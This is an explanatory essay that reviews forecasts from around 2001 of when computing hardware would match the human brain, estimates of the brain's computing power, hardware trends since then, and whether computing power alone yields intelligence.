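# Can computing power carry machines past human intelligence, and what would that mean for defence and society?

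## What was claimed around 2001?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI), also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that can do nearly all the mental work people do, about as well as they do it. Beyond-human AI, or superintelligence, means a machine that outperforms the best people in nearly all mental work. Nobody had built either by 2001, but around that time some roboticists, computer scientists and military officers argued that machines would match and then pass people within a few decades. They based this mainly on computer speed, which had been doubling at short and fairly regular intervals for half a century.

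The best-known of them was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. His book *Mind Children* (1988) treated intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Much of what others wrote around 2001, including in military colleges, relied on his numbers.

### Units, and the machines of the time

Moravec measured computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two whole numbers or fetching one from memory. AI developers today mostly count FLOP instead. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. There is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s, because some instructions do no arithmetic and others do several operations at once. The comparisons below are rough enough to need only the fact that a million MIPS is 10^12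 (a million million) instructions per second.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, made the first version of it in 1965. Strictly, it concerns transistors, not speed, but around 2001 most writers used the name for any steady doubling of computing power. They disagreed about whether the doubling took one year, eighteen months or two years. They were usually interested in price-performance, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys.

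Human-equivalent hardware is a computer whose raw processing power equals some estimate of the brain's, whatever software it runs. A machine could meet that definition and still be unable to do anything a person does.

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, rated Deep Blue's specialised chess chips as equal to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for a whole human brain. He put the same machine at only about 1,000 MIPS for anything other than chess. The largest experimental supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS on general work and cost tens of millions of dollars each.

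Robots had to work with far less computing power. According to Moravec, a computer could follow a white line on a mottled background with 1 MIPS and track a complicated grey patch with 10 MIPS, as cruise missiles did. With 100 MIPS it could follow a road, as Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle Navlab had done on long trips. He estimated that a robot like Navlab had roughly the mental power of a housefly.

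LeBlanc, an officer on a Canadian Forces College course, reported in his paper *Artificial Intelligence* that most observers attributed Deep Blue's victory to raw processing power rather than thinking. People were taking stock of AI partly because the novelist Arthur C. Clarke had chosen 2001 as the year of HAL, his fictional computer with the abilities of a human mind. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) noted that nothing close to HAL existed, although computers could now beat people at games suited to heavy calculation.

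### The argument

The case for machines passing people has three premises:

1. The brain does a finite amount of computing, and researchers can estimate how much.
2. The computing power that a given sum buys keeps doubling.
3. Enough computing power yields intelligence, because the right software will follow once the hardware is there.

The premises about the brain and about doubling together give a date for human-equivalent hardware. Dating human-level AI also requires the premise about software. If all three hold, machines should go past the human level, since the brain's capacity sets no limit on the doubling.

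Writers of the time rarely stated the argument this plainly, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom came close. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), he used estimates of the brain's processing power to project when hardware would match it, then considered ways of creating the software. He concluded that there was a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century.

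Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, by scaling up from the retina, whose work computer-vision programs could roughly imitate. If computing power doubles every year, an estimate that is a thousand times too low delays the result by only ten years, so the argument doesn't depend on an accurate figure. I think much of the argument's appeal came from this, because it made ignorance about the brain seem to matter little.

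The evidence for the doubling was a century of records. Moravec found that the computing power a given sum could buy rose about a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and about a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. He estimated that computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every twelve months in the late 1990s. He suggested that the growth was regular because the pace had become an industry norm, so companies that wanted to grow tried to beat it and those that fell behind lost business.

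Many engineers thought the rapid growth in computing power was nearly over. Moravec replied that engineers had thought so before. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching three micrometres, experienced people wrote articles explaining why components could not shrink much further. Manufacturers then switched to shorter-wavelength light, lower voltages and better insulators, and progress sped up. Similar articles appeared in 1996, and this time Moravec pointed to devices that exploit the wave behaviour of electrons and work better as they get smaller. His argument has some force, but it extrapolates from past successes that each depended on new inventions. Most laboratory demonstrations of the new devices had been at a few degrees above absolute zero.

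The premise about software had the weakest support. Moravec's evidence was that AI programs tended to improve as fast as their developers got better computers. Programs that read printed text became good in the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and they relied on hand-made detectors for the parts of letters. Programs that learned unfamiliar typestyles from examples came after computers passed 100 MIPS. Speech recognition followed a similar path. The pattern is reasonable, but his robot vision examples stopped at about 10,000 MIPS, where he admitted that the data faded, and his claim about human intelligence concerned machines ten thousand times more powerful. *Rise of the Robots* gave 2050 as the date by which machines of 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence, decades after Moravec expected such machines to be cheap.

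By January 2001 the argument had reached the general press. For *Alas, mankind, we knew him …*, Smith (2001) interviewed several people who took it seriously and one or two who were less sure. Justin Rattner, who ran Intel's microprocessor research, expected Moore's law to hold for at least ten more years. He thought machines smarter than people were foreseeable, but said nobody knew how much computing power they would need. Smith also described the views of Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy had expected the doubling to stop around 2010, until progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that it could last another thirty years and produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months.

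Ian Pearson, a futurologist at British Telecom, went further than either. He told Smith that ten years after machines drew level with people, they would be millions of times smarter. Yearly doubling alone can't produce that, because ten doublings multiply computing power by about a thousand. Reaching Pearson's figure would take either much faster doubling or another process, such as computers designing their own successors, an idea then in circulation that Smith also mentioned. The figure also assumes that doubling the computing power makes a machine twice as smart, which nobody had shown.

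### Van Joolen's calculation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on the Battlefields of 2020?*, a research project at the US Army War College, US Navy Commander Vincent van Joolen (2000) wanted senior officers to plan for AI before it existed, because the military buys equipment slowly. He calculated that computers become a thousand times more powerful in ten years, while the army's Comanche helicopter, which planners proposed in 1983, was not due in service until 2005.

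Van Joolen also attributed AI's poor record to slow computers. The field's founders in 1956 had assumed that computers with the right programs could outperform people at everything, but the most powerful computer of their day was 100,000 times slower than a good PC of 2000. In his view, they were right about the goal but several decades too early. This explanation is convenient because it turns past failure into support for the hardware argument, though van Joolen acknowledged that the founders also hadn't known how the brain stores or processes information.

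His method amounts to one formula:

years = log2(target ÷ start) × doubling time

The logarithm to base 2 counts the doublings needed to get from the starting speed to the target. For example, the base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, because three doublings multiply a number by eight.

Van Joolen started with Deep Blue, which he rated at 1,000 gigahertz, or 10^12 operations a second, in 1998. He took two estimates of the brain's speed from the literature, a low one of 10^14 operations a second based on the retina and a high one of 10^19 based on microscope images. The low estimate is 100 times Deep Blue's speed, or 6.6 doublings, so supercomputers doubling in speed each year would reach it in about 2005. The high estimate is ten million times Deep Blue's speed, or 23.3 doublings, which they would reach in about 2022.

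He then argued that the date that matters is the one for an affordable computer, because nobody would use a million-dollar machine to replace a worker who costs far less. A PC of 2000 ran at one gigahertz, which he counted as 10^9 operations a second. The low target was 16.6 doublings away and the high one 33.2, so the PC would match the brain in about 2017 or about 2034.

The top row of the table is his calculation. The other rows repeat it with slower doubling times, rounded up to the next whole year as he did.

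| Doubling time | Supercomputer reaches 10^14 | Supercomputer reaches 10^19 | PC reaches 10^14 | PC reaches 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2005 | 2022 | 2017 | 2034 |
| 18 months | 2008 | 2033 | 2025 | 2050 |
| 2 years | 2012 | 2045 | 2034 | 2067 |

Even a large change in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the predicted date fairly little. Van Joolen's two estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, but with yearly doubling this moves the date by only 17 years, because each tenfold increase adds 3.3 doublings. A longer doubling time lengthens the whole wait in proportion, so going from one year to two moves the later PC date from 2034 to 2067.

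The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption of yearly doubling, which van Joolen's own figures fit badly. He wrote that computing speed had doubled every year since 1966, which would make computers about 17 billion times faster by 2000. He also wrote that the top machine of 1956 cost $500,000 and that a PC 100,000 times as fast cost $2,000 in 2000. That is a 25-million-fold gain per dollar over 44 years, or one doubling every 21 or 22 months. At that pace, his PC dates become roughly 2030 and 2060. He could fairly have replied that the pace had quickened, since Moravec's figures for the late 1990s do show yearly doubling. But the forecast would then depend on the pace of a few very good years continuing for decades.

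Van Joolen's comparison also mixes units. His brain estimates are in bits per second and his computer speeds are in hertz, and he treated one bit per second as about one hertz. One hertz is one tick of a processor's clock per second, and a processor can handle many bits in a tick. An ordinary PC in 2000 worked on 32 bits at a time. If it is credited with 32 bits per tick, it starts five doublings further along, and both PC dates become five years earlier. Moravec's figure for the brain was also 10^14, but he was counting instructions, so the two estimates agree less closely than they seem to.

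Deep Blue was also an odd starting point. No chip ran at anything like 1,000 gigahertz, and the number makes sense only as a total for the chess hardware. Using Moravec's figure for the machine's general-purpose power would make both supercomputer dates ten years later. Van Joolen's starting point is still about right, mostly by luck, because other supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS. He also misdated the Kasparov match to 1998 and called Moore the inventor of the integrated circuit, but neither mistake changes much.

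### Other dates for the hardware

Moravec expected cheap human-equivalent hardware in the 2020s. He made the same argument about cost as van Joolen and added a price, saying that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Both used the same numerical target and the same yearly doubling, so Moravec must have assumed a lower starting point to arrive at a date later than van Joolen's 2017. A yearly doubling that reaches 10^14 only in 2020 or later must start from about 10^8 or less in 2000, a tenth of what van Joolen credited to a PC.

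Moravec had earlier reached roughly that date from different estimates. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a later look back at his own forecasts, he recalled that he had first put the brain at 10 trillion operations per second and expected a $10,000 computer to match it by about 2020 or 2030. By 1998 his forecast required ten times the power at a tenth of the price, which is between six and seven more doublings of computing power per dollar. He still gave the 2020s, because faster progress in the 1990s had made up the difference. The similar date may mean that the forecast was robust, or that two large revisions happened to cancel out.

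A British government project on "cognitive systems", meaning natural and artificial systems that sense, think and learn, produced a similar date. Sharpe (2003), in *Applications and Impact*, used an estimate of 10^16 operations a second for the brain, based on 10^15 connections between brain cells, each performing ten operations a second. On his reading of Moore's law, a £1,000 PC would reach that speed in 2030. Starting from van Joolen's PC of 2000, this requires speed to double every 15 or 16 months, which is slower than van Joolen assumed but faster than Moore's two years.

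Sharpe was much more careful than the others about what the date meant. He reported a consensus among researchers that a simple comparison of power could not support general conclusions about computers matching brains. Too little was known about how nerve cells work together, and even with the right amount of power, engineers would still be at an early stage of working out how to organise it. His own claim was weaker than Moravec's and easier to defend. He thought cheap hardware would change the research, because people could then work on organisation knowing that the basic power was available.

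British defence planners were more cautious still. The Ministry of Defence's *The Impact of Technology*, an essay accompanying its 1998 Strategic Defence Review, gave a doubling time of about eighteen months, or a hundredfold gain in ten years. Van Joolen's figure for ten years was a thousandfold. The ministry also thought it difficult to predict where such technologies would lead more than about five years ahead.

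The Ministry of Defence revised its general outlook soon afterwards. Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, reports that Defence Secretary Geoff Hoon told MPs the ministry had published an updated analysis on 7 February 2001 in two papers, *Defence Policy 2001* and *Future Strategic Context for Defence*. The next stage of that work looked ahead to 2030. In the Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre's *Strategic Trends* (2003), the ministry's analysts were sure that processors would get faster and suggested that progress would outrun Moore's law, but they were unsure of even the order of magnitude of speeds in 2030. Their uncertainty was reasonable, because over 27 years, doubling every two years multiplies speed by about 12,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by about 134 million.

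All of these forecasts, including the careful ones, extend a trend. In *Science Forecasting*, an article in the *Journal of Defence Science*, May (2001) wrote that extrapolation is the standard way to forecast technology, but that it cannot predict the effect of a major breakthrough in basic science, which may lead to radically new technology and change how wars are fought. Nobody can foresee such a breakthrough in detail, but May thought that planners could still study how earlier ones had turned into working technology. He also thought that any defence plan reaching more than 15 to 20 years ahead had to allow for such disruption. Van Joolen's dates for an affordable machine were 17 and 34 years ahead, and Moravec's were more than 20. These forecasts could be wrong in either direction. A discovery about how intelligence works could bring capable machines before the hardware dates, but if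 capable machines need such a discovery, no trend in MIPS can show when it will come.

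## How much computing does a brain do, and has hardware reached it?

The hardware forecasts of 2000 were based on targets of between 10^14 and 10^19 operations a second for matching a human brain. Nobody can measure this number directly, because a brain has no processor clock and does no arithmetic on stored numbers. Any figure is therefore the speed of a computer that could do the same work, and it depends on an assumption about how the computer would do it.

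Carlsmith reviewed the estimates and consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge available to study is a steel one. An engineer could work out how many bricks would be enough to do the job of the steel, but a cleverer design might need far fewer, and no particular number of bricks is "equivalent" to the steel bridge. Similarly, estimates from the brain can at best give an amount of computing that would be enough with the right software.

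The human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons. They send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. The number of synapses is less certain, but most estimates fall between 10^14 and 10^15.

### Scaling up from part of the brain

Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The optic nerve carries the retina's output along about a million fibres, and he assumed that each fibre signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so a million detections take 100 million instructions. Repeating them ten times a second takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he scaled the figure up to 100 million MIPS, or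 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue had played about as well as Kasparov with a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction. If Kasparov could apply only a three-thousandth, the same match would imply a brain about a hundred times as powerful as Moravec estimated.

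The retina calculation also has problems. Carlsmith pointed out that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to different lighting. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The factor for scaling from the retina to the whole brain is also uncertain, ranging from a thousand to a million depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Applying that range to Moravec's retina figure gives between 10^12 and 10^15 for the brain, while applying it to the neural networks gives between 10^16 and 10^20. Carlsmith put little weight on the higher range, since these networks may use far more computing than the task requires.

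He tried the same approach on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the network would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed. To scale this up to a whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual cortex works on this task and how much more computing a network would need to be as good as a person. His middle guesses were 1% and a hundredfold increase, which give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His more extreme guesses widen the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He rightly called the inputs "very made-up", but the estimate still makes it harder to argue that 10^15 FLOP/s is far too low.

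### Counting signals

Another approach is to count the signals that pass through synapses and assign a number of operations to each. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by about ten signals per synapse a second and got 10^16 operations a second. The figure Sharpe produced for the British government came from the same multiplication.

Bostrom got a higher number by assuming much busier neurons. His estimate used 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per synapse per second and five bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17. He thought this was close to an upper limit, because large groups of neurons often fire together and much of their activity may be redundant. Moravec got his lower number by assuming that programmers can exploit this redundancy. He allowed only 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, which he admitted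 was probably too few to simulate a neuron. His figure was for efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons.

Later evidence suggests that Bostrom's firing rate was much too high. Spikes use energy, and the brain runs on only about 20 watts. Carlsmith cited a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who estimated an average of 0.16 spikes a second in the human cortex. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Many laboratory recordings show higher rates, but they may be biased towards active cells, since a neuron that rarely fires is easy to miss. With one signal a second instead of 100, Bostrom's arithmetic gives 2.5 × 10^15.

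Carlsmith used firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses each second. The simplest model treats each event as one addition, in which the strength of the synapse adds to the voltage of the receiving neuron. He allowed up to 100 FLOP per event in case more detail matters, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also included the computation needed to determine whether each neuron fires. Simple models of this need 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents flowing through a neuron's membrane, needs about a million. At a million FLOP/s each, 10^11 neurons would need 10^17 FLOP/s, which is at the top of the same range.

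Learning may fit as well, but the evidence is weaker. Carlsmith argued that many of the processes involved are slow and so shouldn't need much computing per second. Some of the experts he consulted agreed with his range and others didn't.

He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He also warned that he isn't a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

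### Imitating a single neuron

The signal counts assume that a neuron is a fairly simple device. Beniaguev (2023) tested this with Idan Segev and Michael London in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*. They trained artificial networks to predict, to the nearest millisecond, how a detailed computer simulation of one large cortical neuron would respond to varied patterns of incoming spikes. The networks needed five to eight layers to match it well. When the researchers removed the simulated neuron's NMDA receptors, molecules that make its response to combined inputs more complicated, one hidden layer was enough.

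This result could greatly raise the estimate for the brain. The network had about 10 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. If each is used in roughly two operations every millisecond, imitating one neuron takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and imitating 10^11 neurons takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also noted that an early version of the study could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain.

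But much of the computation in that estimate came from the choice of network. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed a model with slowly fading internal memories, which suit the way a neuron adds up its inputs over time. It predicted the same simulated neuron's spikes about as well with 53,000 parameters, and a version that grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed only 8,000. The same rough arithmetic then gives about 10^19 and 1.6 × 10^18 for the brain. The lower figure is more than a thousand times smaller than the estimate from two years earlier, although the understanding of the neuron itself had not changed.

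Even the lowest of these figures is probably too high. They come from modelling a large, complex neuron, while most of the brain's neurons are much smaller cells in the cerebellum. Both groups also tried to reproduce the exact timing of spikes, which may be more detail than thinking needs. However, they were imitating a simulation, and a living neuron may do things the simulation leaves out.

### Limits from energy and communication

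Physics puts a rough ceiling on how much computing the brain can do. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so an ideal machine running on the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith used this to argue that the brain is unlikely to need more than about 10^21 FLOP/s, since an ordinary FLOP erases at least a few bits. The argument has a gap, because the brain need not compute the way ordinary chips do, and in theory a machine can do long computations while erasing very little. Several physicists and neuroscientists told him that the brain falls far short of the limit anyway.

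Other researchers have started from how much information the brain can move around. AI Impacts, a research group, used a benchmark that measures how many links of a random network a computer can follow each second. Counting each spike through a synapse as one link, it estimated that the brain follows between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 links a second. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they could follow in a second, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There is little obvious reason for the ratio to hold for the brain, though, since engineers built those machines to do arithmetic. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication capacity with that of a single AI chip, and his comparison suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

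### Why the answers differ so much

The table shows the arithmetic behind the main estimates. The fourth row gives an upper limit from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which is the same size as the high target van Joolen took from the literature.

| Method | Calculation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Vision programs matched to the retina, scaled by volume | 10^9 × 100,000 | 10^14 |
| Synapses at ten signals a second | 10^15 × 10 | 10^16 |
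| Synapses at 100 signals a second, five bits each | 5 × 10^14 × 100 × 5 | about 10^17 |
| Synapses at 200 signals a second, 1,000 calculations each | 10^14 × 200 × 1,000 | about 10^19 |
| Synapses at energy-limited firing rates, 1 to 100 FLOP each | 10^13 to 10^15 × 1 to 100 | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| A deep network for every neuron | 10^11 × 2 × 10^10 | about 10^21 |

Most of the spread comes from disagreement about how much biological detail a computer has to reproduce. Carlsmith reported figures from a 2008 study in which Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. Tracking the average activity of groups of neurons would take 10^15 FLOP/s, individual spikes 10^18, the cell's chemistry 10^25 and the random behaviour of single molecules 10^43. People at a workshop on the subject mostly expected the necessary level to lie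 between spikes and chemistry. That range is well above Carlsmith's estimate, but they were discussing how to copy a particular brain, which is harder than matching what brains can do.

Bostrom ran into the same problem in 2005. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail on a computer doing 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s for a whole brain, a hundred times his earlier figure. Scaling by the number of neurons instead gives a result ten times higher still.

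The estimate also depends on how many operations are counted for each signal at a synapse. Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per signal to cover the interactions between inputs on a neuron's branches, whereas the simplest model needs one addition. Some simulations update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a signal has arrived. With steps of a millisecond, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, and each update may take several operations. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. Because neurons are silent most of the time, this can reduce the computation by a factor of a thousand or more.

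Newer estimates still differ widely. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) relies on Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a reference unit and reports a range of 10^15 to 10^17 in the literature. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives figures from 8.6 × 10^16 to 6.24 × 10^18. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that researchers still don't know which biological details a faithful copy of a brain requires, and propose finding out through experiments on worms, fish larvae and fruit flies, whose nervous systems are small enough to map and record in detail.

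For judging the old forecasts, 10^15 seems a reasonable central figure, give or take a factor of a hundred. Numbers above 10^17 mostly depend on the assumption that a machine must copy the brain's mechanisms closely, but the forecasters were interested in machines that could do the brain's work.

### Memory and data movement

A computer needs memory as well as speed. Moravec allowed one byte of memory for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 million megabytes. This gave the brain one megabyte per MIPS, the same ratio he found in computers from the 1940s to the 1990s. Bostrom relied on a similar ratio and concluded that speed would be the bottleneck, so forecasters could largely ignore memory.

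Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory capacity and the speed of links between chips, not raw processing power, now limit simulations of mammal brains. They reported that every two years, processing speed has tripled, while the speed of moving data in and out of memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by a factor of 1.4. Over twenty years, those rates multiply processing speed by about 59,000, memory speed by about 110 and link speed by about 29.

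The largest brain simulation to date shows the effect. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly 1% of the nodes' combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18. Neurons send short messages to scattered destinations. The average message was 357 bytes, but computer networks need packets of several thousand bytes to approach full speed. Memory was also tight, even though the nodes had more than 10 million gigabytes in total, so the program can recompute a synapse's details when needed instead of storing them.

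Feng and colleagues built the simulation to study brain disorders, and it doesn't perform the mental tasks that people do, so its speed is weak evidence of the minimum computing power a thinking machine would need. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) suggests that a human-scale simulation with more lifelike neurons or synapses would easily exceed the capacity of today's largest supercomputers.

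### What hardware has done since 2000

Supercomputer speeds matched the forecasts quite well. The fastest machine of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, and by October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14, according to Bostrom. That is a doubling about every 13 months, and Blue Gene/L's speed exceeded Moravec's figure for the brain. The TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of equations, recorded IBM's Roadrunner above 10^15 FLOP/s in June 2008 and Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, above 10^18 in June 2022. A thousandfold gain in fourteen years is a doubling every 17 months.

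Part of this growth came from higher spending. In 1998 the US government ordered an $85 million machine that would do 10^13 operations a second. Japan's Fugaku, which Carlsmith put at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, cost about $1 billion, including development. Computing power per dollar therefore doubled about every 20 months, much more slowly than the yearly doubling van Joolen assumed.

Processors did not keep getting faster in the way he expected. He measured a PC by its clock speed, which was one gigahertz in 2000 and would have reached about 130,000 gigahertz by 2017 if it had doubled every year. Instead, clock speeds levelled off at 3 to 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s and have since risen slowly to between 5 and 6. The earlier increases were possible because smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages, which kept the heat under control. Once voltages stopped falling, faster clocks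 would have made chips too hot to cool.

Manufacturers put the extra transistors into more processing units instead. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card from 2022, has 16,384 small units, each doing two operations per tick at about 2.5 gigahertz, for a total of 82.5 trillion FLOP/s. In 2000, Bostrom noted the growing emphasis on machines with many processors and suggested treating Moore's law as a statement about computing power per dollar. Software has to split its work into many pieces to benefit from many processors, and neural networks suit this very well.

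The RTX 4090 cost $1,599 at launch. Its successor, the RTX 5090, passed 10^14 FLOP/s in 2025 at a list price of $1,999. Data-centre chips do more, partly because they use shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and has sold for roughly $30,000, and the later B200 does a little over twice as much. At the 64-bit precision that the TOP500 uses, the H100 runs at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. Speed with shorter numbers is probably the fairer comparison with a brain, because one study that Carlsmith cited estimated that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and he guessed that 8-bit operations would be precise enough.

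The doubling time for computing power per dollar depends on which hardware one compares. Between van Joolen's $2,000 PC of 2000 and the RTX 4090, it was about 16 months. That figure overstates the trend because it includes a one-time switch from general-purpose processors to graphics chips and leaves out the price of the computer needed to run the card. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, compared 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling time of about two and a half years.

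The next table compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Dates after 2026 assume that the two-and-a-half-year doubling continues from the RTX 4090.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer at 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Supercomputer at 10^15 | about 2005 | 2008 |
| Supercomputer at 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Supercomputer at 10^19 | 2022 | about 2023 for AI clusters with 16-bit numbers |
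| $10,000 computer at 10^13 | 2020 to 2030 | before 2020 |
| PC at 10^14 | 2017, or the 2020s | 2022 to 2025 |
| PC at 10^16 | 2030 | about 2040 |
| PC at 10^19 | 2034 | mid-2060s |

Moravec's forecasts were the most accurate. His early forecast of a $10,000 machine at 10^13 was too cautious, since Nvidia's V100 chip offered ten times that speed for about $10,000 by 2020. His later forecast, human-equivalent hardware for about $1,000 in the 2020s, was almost exactly right on speed after adjusting for inflation, since $1,000 in 1998 is worth a little under $2,000 now. It was badly wrong on memory, because the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about a three-thousandth of what he thought a brain needs.

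Van Joolen's supercomputer dates held up, but his first PC date was five to eight years too early, and his second looks about three decades too early. Sharpe's date for a £1,000 PC will probably prove about ten years too early. The forecasts for cheap machines depended on price-performance alone, whereas governments and companies could keep supercomputers on schedule by paying more.

### Energy, chips and power supply

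Large AI companies can now buy far more computing power than any of the early forecasters thought a brain needed. A data centre with 200,000 chips, about as many as Elon Musk's company xAI reported at its Colossus site in 2025, has a peak speed of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s if each chip does 10^15. That is twenty times van Joolen's high target and 200,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. It is only a tenth of what the first neuron-imitation result implies, so a determined sceptic can still claim that hardware hasn't matched the brain. Peak speed also overstates the computing a data centre does in practice, because chips sit idle while they wait for data.

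The brain still uses less energy than an H100 for the same amount of computing, but the size of its advantage depends on how much computing it is estimated to do. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so it does about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it is about 35 times as efficient. That ratio would be 3.5 at 10^14 FLOP/s and 3,500 at 10^17. The 200,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts before cooling, as much as seven million brains.

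Moravec expected the chip industry to find a way around every obstacle as long as there was enough money in it. So far it mostly has, by reshaping silicon transistors rather than using the quantum devices he had in mind. Each step has cost more than the last. Bostrom put the price of a modern chip factory at over $2 billion in the late 1990s, and a leading one can now cost $20 billion. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using printing machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Three companies supply nearly all the fast memory that goes with those chips, so a shortage at any of these firms holds up AI chip supply for everyone.

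Electricity supply is harder to speed up with money, since a new power plant or grid connection can take years. If matching the brain takes 10^15 operations per second, this limits only how many human-equivalent machines can run at once. If it takes 10^21, then at the H100's efficiency even one machine would need a million chips and 700 megawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

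## Is enough computing power sufficient for intelligence?

By most estimates of the brain's computing power, the hardware that Moravec and van Joolen were waiting for now exists. Their forecasts also assumed that capable software would follow once researchers had computers fast enough to run it.

Moravec already held this view as a graduate student at Stanford. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he called for a millionfold increase in processing power. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", doubted the conclusion. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he wrote that the field's current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach it if programmed well enough, but allowed that the shortest path might include Moravec's millionfold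 increase. These claims are consistent, because more computing power can be part of the quickest route without being sufficient or strictly necessary.

### Why AI stood still for thirty years

Moravec argued that AI achieved so little between 1960 and 1990 because its researchers got none of the hundred-thousandfold increase in general computing power. In the early 1960s they used some of the largest computers available, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. As funding shrank, they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A Vax computer of the early 1980s cost $100,000, a Sun workstation a few years later cost $10,000, and a basic PC of 1990 cost $1,000, but all of them ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 there was no reason to buy anything cheaper, so the computing power behind a typical AI program rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

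Chess programs improved steadily through the decades when the rest of AI stood still. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Moravec attributed the improvement to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine.

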